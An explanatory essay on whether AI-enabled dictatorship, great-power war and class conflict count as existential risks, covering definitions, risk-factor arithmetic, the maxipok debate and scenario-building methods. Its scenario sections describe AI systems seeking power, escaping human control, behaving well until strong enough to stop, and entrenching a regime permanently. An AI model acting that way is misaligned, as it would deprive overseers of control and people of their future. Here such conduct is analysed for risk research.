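# Totalitarianism, great-power war and class conflict as existential risks from AI: how the scenarios are built and whether they should set priorities

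## What existential risk means and how political harms came to be counted under it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe is an event or process in which either happens. For many years, most researchers who wrote about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) focused on the danger of a machine far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers never intended. Others worry about what people could do to one another with AI. A dictator might become impossible to overthrow, the strongest states might go to war, or the owners of AI might stop needing anyone else's work. These researchers use scenarios to make their case, giving step-by-step accounts of how today's world could reach a catastrophe.

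Humanity has so far survived dictatorship, war and class conflict, so whether any of them can be an existential risk depends on what the term covers.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people a risk threatens, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each of them would fare, and can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

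"Terminal" covers more than death in this scheme. Bostrom's examples include a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. A world tyranny with no way out would do the same kind of harm to all of humanity. But Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been one.

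By contrast, Bostrom set almost no minimum for how probable a danger must be. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule out that outcome. So a danger can be listed on weak evidence, and readers can infer little from its inclusion about how much attention it deserves.

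Bostrom's original list of existential risks included two political outcomes. In one, a misguided world government uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, then permanently halts technological progress. In the other, a repressive global regime allows only a small part of the good that advanced technology makes possible. Bostrom wrote that a small group could set up such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence (an AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence) and could choose its goals. Bostrom thought the halting of progress much less likely than sudden extinction, but gave "substantial probability" to the class of outcomes that includes the repressive regime. Bostrom conceded that nobody can say which futures belong in that class without first settling what is desirable. Extinction is easy to recognise, but people who disagree about what makes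 a good society will also disagree about which social orders belong in the class.

Toby Ord gives a later and simpler definition in *The precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", wording that also appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord explains that by focusing on humanity he does not mean to exclude other animals, the environment or whatever beings may succeed us.

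For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. This happens in three kinds of outcome: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation does not come back. An unrecoverable dystopia is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

The third kind can include political outcomes because it requires only a social order that has little or no value and cannot be reversed, even if there is no mass death and no cities are ruined. A lasting world dictatorship would fit, and so might a class order in which most people have permanently lost any say over their lives. A war between great powers would more naturally lead to extinction or collapse, though the victor could also impose a dystopia.

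Definitions differ on how permanent a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One choice is whether to judge by what happens afterwards or by what the prospects were at the time. Someone who judges by prospects must then choose between lost potential and lost expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose a world dictatorship leaves its subjects one chance in fifty of ever getting free. Expected value collapses on the day the regime takes power, so by that measure the catastrophe has already happened. If potential means the best future still open, much of it remains. And if the regime falls after three centuries, anyone who judges by actual events will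 call it a disaster from which humanity recovered. The three tests agree about extinction, but their results can differ for dictatorship, so a writer who calls a political outcome existential should state which test the claim rests on.

### Societal-scale harm, risk factors and scenarios

Many of the harms people fear from AI would be very bad but not permanent. In *TASRA*, their classification of AI risks, the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) use the term "societal-scale harm" for harm to an entire society, and also for harm to individuals or groups once it is widespread enough. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, so the crash was a societal-scale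 harm but nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) draws an analogy with cancer, noting that someone who wants to prevent it may achieve more through policies against smoking than by funding chemotherapy. His political example is the decline of public debate. He argues that if polarisation and foreign manipulation leave the leading democracies unable to deliberate competently, those democracies will be worse at steering the development of advanced AI. How much such a factor matters depends on how far it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe.

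A scenario describes how present conditions could lead to a stated outcome, and it need not be a prediction. In *AI Governance* (2018), an earlier research agenda, Dafoe opens by supposing that one year from now a leading laboratory comes to believe that profound progress may be near, and that with a big push it would probably reach superhuman capabilities in strategically important fields 6 to 24 months later. The scenario is meant to show what governments and laboratories would wish they had prepared. Dafoe thinks such foresight has limits. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the actual negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, technical details and the characters of a few officials. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for the international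 control of AI, written many years ahead, to fail in the same way, but still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it builds competence.

### From a misaligned machine to political harms

Bostrom listed both a badly programmed superintelligence and a totalitarian world regime as existential risks, but researchers gave most of their effort to the first. In 2023, Critch and Russell observed that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks still dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system, meaning one AI whose goals differ from those of the people it should serve. Dafoe suggests this is because misalignment is the most novel and concrete of the ways humans could lose power, and the one whose cause is closest to the harm.

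Dafoe did much to widen the subject. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, May 2018) reported his view that extreme risks, including mass unemployment, inequality and the concentration of markets in a few firms, could arise even if AI technology stopped advancing and people only added data, sensors and computing power. If he is right, AI could cause political harms without superintelligence.

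Dafoe's research agenda, which followed in August, named four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values, and the slow erosion of values through competition. Dafoe mentioned human extinction or other permanent loss only in the entry on misaligned systems. According to the preface, a focus on extreme risks need not mean that they are likely. The agenda listed the political harms alongside misalignment without settling whether they belonged in the same class.

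Dafoe supplied the missing argument in the 2020 essay. He wrote that superintelligence is sufficient for existential risk from AI but not necessary. We can also think of AI as a varied population of systems with no dominant agent, or as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity that changes how people work, govern and fight. AI can then cause harm without any accident or misuse. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for these. Dafoe calls such risks structural. At the extreme, he writes, AI could help bring about a robust global totalitarianism and with it a permanent lock-in of bad values. Inequality and authoritarian control could also make governments less competent and so amplify other existential risks. The same development can therefore be a catastrophe in itself or a risk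 factor for a different one, and anyone who builds a scenario has to decide which they mean.

The fullest version of the list is in Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. *AI Governance* describes four clusters of risk, the first of which had grown into "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". A shrinking share of income for labour, with a few winners taking most of what remains, could "erode the position of labor and the relative equality underpinning democracy". Such shocks could destabilise the social order, while surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons would make a totalitarian state harder to overthrow.

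The second cluster is great-power war. AI could speed up a crisis until events move faster than people can decide how to respond, or it could give one side so large an advantage from striking first that waiting looks dangerous. In the third cluster, Dafoe links the problem of controlling AI to the much older problem of controlling powerful institutions. Societies have never fully learned to control their armies, corporations and parties, as military coups show, and AI that strengthens some of these institutions would make both problems harder. The fourth cluster is value erosion. Under intense competition, whoever gives up safety, privacy or equality for an advantage tends to win, and the others must follow.

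Of the three political harms, class conflict has the weakest case for being counted as an existential risk at this stage. Dafoe writes about inequality and the position of labour, and notes that resistance from people who fear displacement has ranged in the past from demands for minor regulation to revolution. But he does not explain in the chapter how a struggle between owners and workers would lead to a permanent outcome, and anyone who wants to call class conflict existential needs to explain this.

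The best-known public document on the subject is much narrower than this list. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* declared that the danger of human extinction through AI deserves priority worldwide, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

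The word "other" places extinction from AI within a broader group of dangers to whole societies, but the signatories did not endorse a political scenario. The sentence does not mention dictatorship or inequality, and it includes nuclear war as a comparison, not as something AI might cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, separate from the future threat to human existence. The statement is therefore good evidence that leading researchers and executives took extinction seriously, but it doesn't show what they thought about lasting tyranny. A few weeks later, Critch and Russell explicitly made the wider claim that societal-scale harm from AI, and even extinction, could have sources other than a single misaligned system.

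### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Several things these writers treated as hypothetical have since happened. Dafoe listed engineering, science, cyber-operations and AI research itself among the fields where superhuman AI would matter most. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, programs take over the work of managers, then learn software engineering and improve one another, until companies without people trade mainly among themselves.

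By December 2026 the early steps in these scenarios have happened. AI models work as agents, carrying out long tasks independently with computers and other tools, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day or longer. At the leading laboratories they help to build their successors by writing most of the code and doing part of the research. They have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades and found weaknesses in cryptography. Methods for keeping these systems to their makers' intentions, and for detecting when they depart from them, remain imperfect. The later steps are still conjecture. They include an economy that runs without human workers, a police force or army that a ruler can command without the cooperation of its members, and a war that machines escalate before anyone can intervene. Each early step that happens makes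 the whole chain more probable by removing one uncertainty, but the remaining steps still need their own evidence.

### Before a scenario decides where money goes

Dafoe acknowledges that setting priorities becomes both harder and more important once the subject is widened so far that nearly every change in society might lead to catastrophe by some route. It is easy only for someone who gives most areas no weight. A foundation asked to put AI-enabled dictatorship ahead of engineered pandemics needs to know whether the proposed end state is permanent and drastic and, if not, how much it raises the probability of one that is. It also has to check whether each step follows from the last, how probable the steps are together, and what observation would count against the scenario. Bostrom warned that people overrate futures that make good stories, so the foundation should not give a scenario more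 weight for being vivid.

Bostrom adds in the same paper that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if it is substantially probable and if human action can significantly change that probability. By this test, a dictatorship scenario could be plausible at every step and still be a poor guide to spending if nobody can identify a step that money or law would change.

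## Deciding whether a dictatorship, a war or a class order counts as existential

A scenario can treat a political harm, such as a war, as an existential catastrophe in itself or as a risk factor for one. If the war is the catastrophe, the scenario ends once nobody can undo the harm, and the writer has to explain why humanity would never recover. If the war is a risk factor, the scenario continues to extinction, collapse or some other permanent loss. The writer can then grant that humanity would recover from the war itself, but has to name the later loss and explain how the war makes it more likely.

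### Three tests

An outcome is an existential catastrophe in itself if the loss to humanity is large enough, enough of humanity bears it, and no one can reverse it.

Greaves counts an event as existential if it destroys a large fraction of the value that human extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% as the threshold but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague. The choice makes no difference for extinction, but it can for political outcomes. A political order that left humanity with a third of the value it could have had would count as existential at 50% but not at 90%.

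When Bostrom first classified risks in 2002, the widest scope on his scale was "global". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added "pan-generational" scope, for harm that reaches all or almost all future generations, and required it of existential risks. A tyrant who rules every living person can still fail this test if the tyranny is brief, and Bostrom's chart places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential area. A tyrant who rules only one country is even further from meeting it, unless that country goes on to control everyone else's future.

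A political harm will reach all later generations only if nobody can reverse it, so many disputes depend on whether recovery is possible. Greaves shows why this test is needed with a deliberately unrealistic case. This century, a sadist creates more people than can be expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in torment. Then the sadist dies and life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but later generations keep their prospects. Greaves includes permanence in her preferred definition to exclude such cases, because the dangers that worry people in practice would make the whole of the future worse.

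A scenario also needs a mechanism that would keep the regime in place permanently, because a regime can last a long time and still end. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, takes one from earlier work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A ruler could give an advanced AI the task of enforcing a constitution. The AI could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and reload old versions to check that its goals had not changed. Human officials cannot copy or reload themselves, and their successors may think differently.

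A shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. One commenter doubted that such an AI would stay fixed, because it would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals and even what its concepts meant. Nobody has yet governed a country this way, so neither side has direct evidence.

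### Three hard cases

A world war that killed half of humanity, about four billion people, would be far deadlier than any war so far, but it would not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only total extinction would end the history that could fill that time. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well return even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims that a war would cause a permanent collapse needs to explain why civilisation would not recover.

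But survivors who can rebuild may not rebuild well. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published one researcher's judgement that a catastrophe on this scale could damage the culture and institutions on which scientific and social progress depend, or upset a fairly favourable balance between states. Survivors would then face other global dangers for longer and with less protection. On this view, disasters that kill a large share of humanity pose roughly as much total risk to its long-term prospects as extinction events do. The researcher gives no calculation, but the argument is a good reason to treat the war as a serious risk factor.

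A dictatorship that ruled the whole world for 1,000 years and then fell would not be an existential catastrophe if people regained everything afterwards. At today's population, some hundred billion people would live and die under it. But 1,000 years is a millionth of Parfit's billion years, and Bostrom writes that even a delay of several million years is "brief" when one judges the whole of humanity's future.

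That "if" matters because a regime can fall and still have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi list questions that people might settle permanently in the coming century, such as the legal rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. They also describe a dictator who at first secures power for only ten years, uses them to gain another twenty, and within that time obtains an AI that can entrench the regime forever. The 1,000-year scenario should therefore specify what the regime decides while it lasts and whether its successors could change those decisions.

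The verdict also depends on knowing that the regime will fall, which nobody could know in its first century. For a dictatorship that falls against long odds, Greaves suggests calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the liberation an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as the takeover was bad. On this account, preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, even though things turned out much better than anyone had reason to expect.

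The hardest case is a permanent hereditary underclass that lives in material comfort. The owners of AI pass their power to their children, and everyone else has food, medicine and leisure but no power and no prospect of gaining any. This order is permanent by assumption and covers nearly all of humanity, so whether it counts as existential depends on how much people lose. The loss may seem very small to people who care only about comfort, but those who value self-government or equal standing may think that humanity has lost most of what mattered.

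Bostrom uses the term "flawed realisation" for futures in which humanity develops mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot feasibly correct this. His example, which most people would accept, is a small population living in misery in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. A comfortable underclass is very different from this. He also allows for doubtful cases. If we are unsure whether an outcome would be bad but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to avoid it, and we may count it as an existential risk if we can reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. Many social orders that some reasonable people detest would meet this low standard.

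Comfort is only part of what is at stake. If a small class controls humanity's resources for ever, most of the value of the future depends on what that class does with them. MacAskill and Assadi make this point about a lasting world dictator, under whom society could end up anywhere from as bad as possible to as good as possible. An underclass without power also cannot keep its comfort if later owners decide to withdraw it. So a scenario about class has to describe the owners' aims as well as everyone else's living standards.

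### AI already in use as a risk factor

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied Dafoe's idea that AI can be dangerous without superintelligence to AI already in use, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, recognise faces and help with cyber-attacks. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, they hypothesised that these systems could raise the probability of existential catastrophes from other sources, such as nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics.

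One proposed causal path from AI to nuclear war begins with a change in how governments see one another. They come to regard AI as the basis of economic and military power, and each fears that a rival will get ahead. That fear alone can feed an arms race, even if it is exaggerated. AI also changes the balance between attack and defence in computer networks, which adds to the tension. If the competition turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. A large nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter, with widespread famine and possibly human extinction.

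Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the paths from AI to the sources of existential risk but gave no probabilities. Rivalry between states affected five of their six sources, and surveillance affected only one, a stable repressive regime. They took this as a tentative reason to study rivalry more, while calling such inferences "speculative at best". The caution is right, because one strong effect can matter more than five weak ones. They also left out most of the ways in which AI could reduce these risks, so the diagram cannot show whether AI raises the total risk.

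The paper classes war between great powers as a risk factor, since such a war encourages the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Following Ord's definition, it classes a stable repressive regime that rests on AI surveillance as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

### The arithmetic of a risk factor

Suppose that war between great powers has a 20% chance of happening this century. Suppose also that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% if the war happens and 1% if it does not. The total is then

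20% × 5% + 80% × 1% = 1.0% + 0.8% = 1.8%.

If war were impossible and nothing else changed, the chance would be 1%. War therefore accounts for 0.8 percentage points, or a little under half of the total. Futures with a war contribute 1.0 point, but 0.2 points of that (20% × 1%) would have arisen anyway. Multiplying the chance of war by the difference it makes gives the same result more quickly: 20% × (5% − 1%) = 0.8%. By the same formula, a treaty that cut the chance of war from 20% to 15% would lower existential risk by 0.2 points.

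All this assumes that the war causes the whole difference between 5% and 1%, but some or all of it may have other causes. The futures that contain a war are likely to be ones in which governments already distrust one another, build dangerous weapons and rush the development of AI, all of which would be dangerous even without a war. If diplomats prevented the war in exactly those futures but the distrust remained, the chance of catastrophe there might fall only to 3%. The total would then be 20% × 3% + 80% × 1% = 1.4%, so the war would account for 0.4 percentage points of the risk, half the earlier figure. If the chance stayed at 5%, preventing the war would not reduce existential risk at all.

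Greaves analyses a similar confusion between evidence and cause in a case she calls "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that AI has made its rule permanent. When the population finds out, any sensible estimate of humanity's prospects falls sharply, but the discovery only reveals damage that the takeover had already done. To separate evidence from cause, Greaves considers what would follow if an event happened, without revising beliefs about what came before it. For war, this means comparing two worlds that have the same leaders, weapons and rivalries but differ in whether the war breaks out. Scenario builders cannot get that comparison directly from historical records, so they have to argue for it.

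### Arguments for and against the label

Calling a political outcome existential draws attention to its permanence. If outcomes were ranked by deaths, a bloodless seizure of world power would come below a small civil war, even though the seizure might determine how everyone lives from then on. The label also justifies acting early. Societies often improve their laws after learning from a disaster, but they might never get that chance if the disaster is permanent.

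One objection is that the label "existential" is applied too broadly. Greaves has some sympathy for people who dislike the word for outcomes in which everyone goes on existing, and she keeps it mainly for continuity with earlier work. Including risk factors broadens it much further. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's list of them includes corporate lobbying and the carbon emissions from training AI models. They also note that someone who thinks it bad for world power to shift towards Asia could call that shift a risk factor, although they describe this view as centred on Europe and the United States. A government could use the same reasoning to present a rival's success as a threat to humanity. Asking how many percentage points a factor adds to the risk gives some protection against this, because it shows when a factor adds almost nothing.

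The label "existential" can also lead people to give recoverable disasters too little priority. This is a separate complaint from the charge that it distracts them from harm AI already does. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same arithmetic, saving the four billion people who die in the world war described above is worth no more than a cut of 0.00004 percentage points. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the method. Even someone who accepts it should not ignore the war, because a war on that scale could easily raise existential risk by far more than 0.00004 percentage points.

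### Whether futures divide into two groups

MacAskill and Assadi object to the label "existential" because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. They criticise a rule that Bostrom named "maxipok", under which people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

In one thought experiment, terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government (99% × 100) and 95 with it (100% × 95). Maxipok still recommends the government,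 because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The rule would be safe if every likely future were either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three arguments for it:

- Any decent society might gradually converge on the best one. They reply that a dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.
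- Value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come close to. They reply that suffering seems to have no matching floor, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.
- The best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that any other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may divide the future's resources between them, and only some may use their share well.

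If the third argument is right, a free and prosperous society that uses its resources in ordinary ways also misses nearly all possible value, and the scenario with a comfortable underclass is hardly worse. This is awkward for political scenarios, because the label "existential" would no longer distinguish tyranny from freedom.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The war in the arithmetic above would qualify, because if an existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value, a policy that lowered the chance of war by 2.5 points would reach the threshold by itself. But for most political outcomes nobody can estimate value to within 0.1%, so the new boundary will be at least as hard to apply as the old one.

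The replies to *Against Maxipok* defend the rule in a more modest form. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so a case where it gives the wrong answer does not refute it. A critic would have to show that another rule does better in practice, and the commenter thought that MacAskill and Assadi had not done so. The same commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes even by the stricter of Greaves's two thresholds, and maxipok would usually give the right answer. The commenter offered this version as an intuition, and whether it holds depends on disputed values as much as on facts.

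Another commenter thought that maxipok was easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a real advantage when the danger is extinction, but a much weaker one for lasting dictatorship or a permanent class order, because governments may not agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

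## Building a scenario from the present to the catastrophe

A scenario of existential catastrophe has to connect conditions people can check today to an irreversible loss. Engineers in dangerous industries have built such chains of events for decades. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies their methods to AI and defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from one hazard to one concrete harm. The person building the scenario divides the chain into measurable stages and states which safeguards would have to fail at each stage for the chain to continue.

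### The steps, with an automated war as the example

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause and illustrates them with short stories. The causes are people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes governments and companies into taking risks, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. In the story "Automated Warfare", military officials start by asking AI systems for advice, which turns out to be better than their own judgement. Then a new weapon makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect. The officials fear that they would have no time to respond, so they let AI control more and more of the retaliation. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system wrongly reports an attack and strikes back at once. The other side's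 systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone has worked out how it began.

Anyone who wants to turn this into an existential scenario should choose the ending first, because that shows which links are missing. Here they all come after the war, since the story stops with both sides devastated and still lacks a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone who chooses extinction as the ending has to explain why nobody survives anywhere.

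Next, the builder sets out the starting conditions, including who makes the decisions, what they want and what they already have, and separates the facts from the assumptions. Some of the conditions for "Automated Warfare" existed when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. They cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and that might later have struck back without human involvement. But they invented the weapon that makes surprise attacks much easier, and the officials' fear depends on that weapon.

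For each link, the scenario's writer should then state who does what, and why. "Tensions rise and war breaks out" leaves out a decision that somebody has to make. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link in a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not carry over to the next. For example, proof that generals take advice from AI would not show that they would let it launch missiles.

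At most links in the chain of events, someone could act differently. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. "Automated Warfare" requires that nobody is left in Petrov's position, so it has to explain why every side removed people like him and why no treaty kept them there. Counting the safeguards is not enough, because several may depend on the same communications network or institution and fail together.

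A branch that avoids one catastrophe can lead to another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of surveillance that stops terrorists but helps a totalitarian regime entrench itself. The scenario builder therefore has to follow each branch to its end.

Finally, the builder lists signs that each link is happening, preferably ones that would appear early enough for people to act. For the automated war, these could be orders that drop human approval for a counterstrike, or exercises in which commanders only watch. The builder should also state what would count against a link. If two hostile states both kept human approval through a serious crisis, the claim that competition forces states to drop it would look weaker. Much of this evidence would be secret, and the builder should acknowledge this, because outsiders get no warning from a link they can't observe.

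### A list of premises

Builders can write up the result in several forms. The barest is a list of premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen. The best-known list for AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns machines that take power from people, but the form would suit a dictatorship or a war equally well. Carlsmith's six premises all concern the period up to 2070:

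1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and the world around them.
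2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever they encountered in use, than to build ones that would but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do encounter situations in which they seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects, for example more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
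5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each of his six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so each is a link, a step whose probability depends on the steps before it. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

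With a list like this, critics have to say which premise they reject, and researchers can look for evidence one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does the latter by matching Carlsmith's premises to a set of similar claims and reviewing the evidence for some of those claims.

The weakness of the form is that a single premise can cover years of events. The fifth covers the whole contest between people and machines. Carlsmith discusses this contest at length outside the six premises, and expects that people might contain a series of worsening failures, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. Each failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. This correction could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn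 from one failure before the next, if careful developers lost out to careless ones, or if dangerous systems behaved well until they were strong enough to stop doing so.

The list also leaves out other ways the catastrophe could happen. For instance, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. Carlsmith therefore treats his estimate as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind. A list of premises about dictatorship that began with a coup would have the same gap, since an elected government could also become a dictatorship.

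### A decision tree

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes two kinds of tree that engineers use to cover routes a single list would miss. An event tree starts with one event and works forward to its possible outcomes. A fault tree starts with the failure to be avoided and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" where several must occur together and "or" where any one is enough. For the automated war, an event tree would start from the false alarm and branch on whether a person checks it. A fault tree would start from "nobody checks the alarm" and trace that back to a government that abolished the job of checking, or to a warning time too short for anyone to use.

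Critch and Russell used the principle of the fault tree to classify societal-scale harms from AI. If the answers to each question cover all possibilities, every harm has a place on the tree. Their questions are whether the people who created the AI form a unified group that is accountable for it, and whether they meant to cause harm.

| Question about the creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
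|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, mainly accountable for the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

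The tree is useful for finding scenarios people would otherwise overlook. In a story that Critch and Russell wrote for the "worse than expected" type, many governments use AI software to negotiate treaties. The software has learned to keep its users engaged, so it settles small disputes to the officials' satisfaction while making the agreements between their governments ever more complicated. The governments come to depend on it, and trade slowly declines. Wars become more frequent because states have less reason to cooperate, even though no ruler wants a war and no arms race causes one.

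But a tree of this kind only classifies a harm, and a scenario also needs a chain of events. For diffusion of responsibility, Critch and Russell told a story about companies that run without people and trade mainly among themselves, and reduced it to four steps. First, AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Second, competition leads companies to hand over control little by little. Third, people cannot agree on when or how far to slow this down. Fourth, the companies supply one another in a closed loop and no longer have any commercial reason to protect human beings. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people cannot easily shut them down because they rely on the companies for basic needs.

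Critch and Russell point out that a tree can cover every case and still be useless, for example if it asked whether the day of the month was a prime number. Their questions fit some political scenarios badly. Suppose a ruler takes over a surveillance system that a company built to catch shoplifters. The questions concern the company's intentions, so the harm is classified as bigger or worse than expected, and the classification omits the ruler's role. The automated war could fit two categories. Each army built its weapons to do harm, which is state weaponisation, but no single group is accountable for the way the two sides' systems set each other off.

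### Kasirzadeh's systems model

A systems model suits scenarios in which several harms reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses one to challenge the assumption that an existential catastrophe must come from a single overwhelming event. She finds this assumption in Bostrom's work on superintelligence and in Ord's statement that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history.

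She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. On this view, existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or cause a decline it cannot recover from. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

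In a decisive scenario, one superintelligent system causes the first disturbance and can reach almost every part of society. Each resource it gains makes the next easier to take, and nothing counteracts this. In an accumulative scenario, many ordinary AI systems cause local disturbances, each of which reaches only some parts of society. These disturbances combine and strengthen one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later adopted the same distinction for failures that arise when many AI systems interact.

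Kasirzadeh divides the world into subsystems and concentrates on three. In the economic subsystem, AI replaces routine mental work, especially in medium-skill services, and automated trading spreads shocks between markets. The gains go mostly to people who already have the means to adapt. In the political subsystem, governments decide how to fund and regulate AI, while AI gives them and others new ways to monitor and mislead the public. Surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance, and each round weakens democratic institutions. In the military subsystem, defence needs shape AI research, and the resulting weapons alter relations between states.

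The three subsystems roughly match the dangers of class conflict, dictatorship and war. For political scenarios, the model has the advantage that any of these dangers can start or worsen the others, whereas a list of premises would have to put them in a fixed order.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

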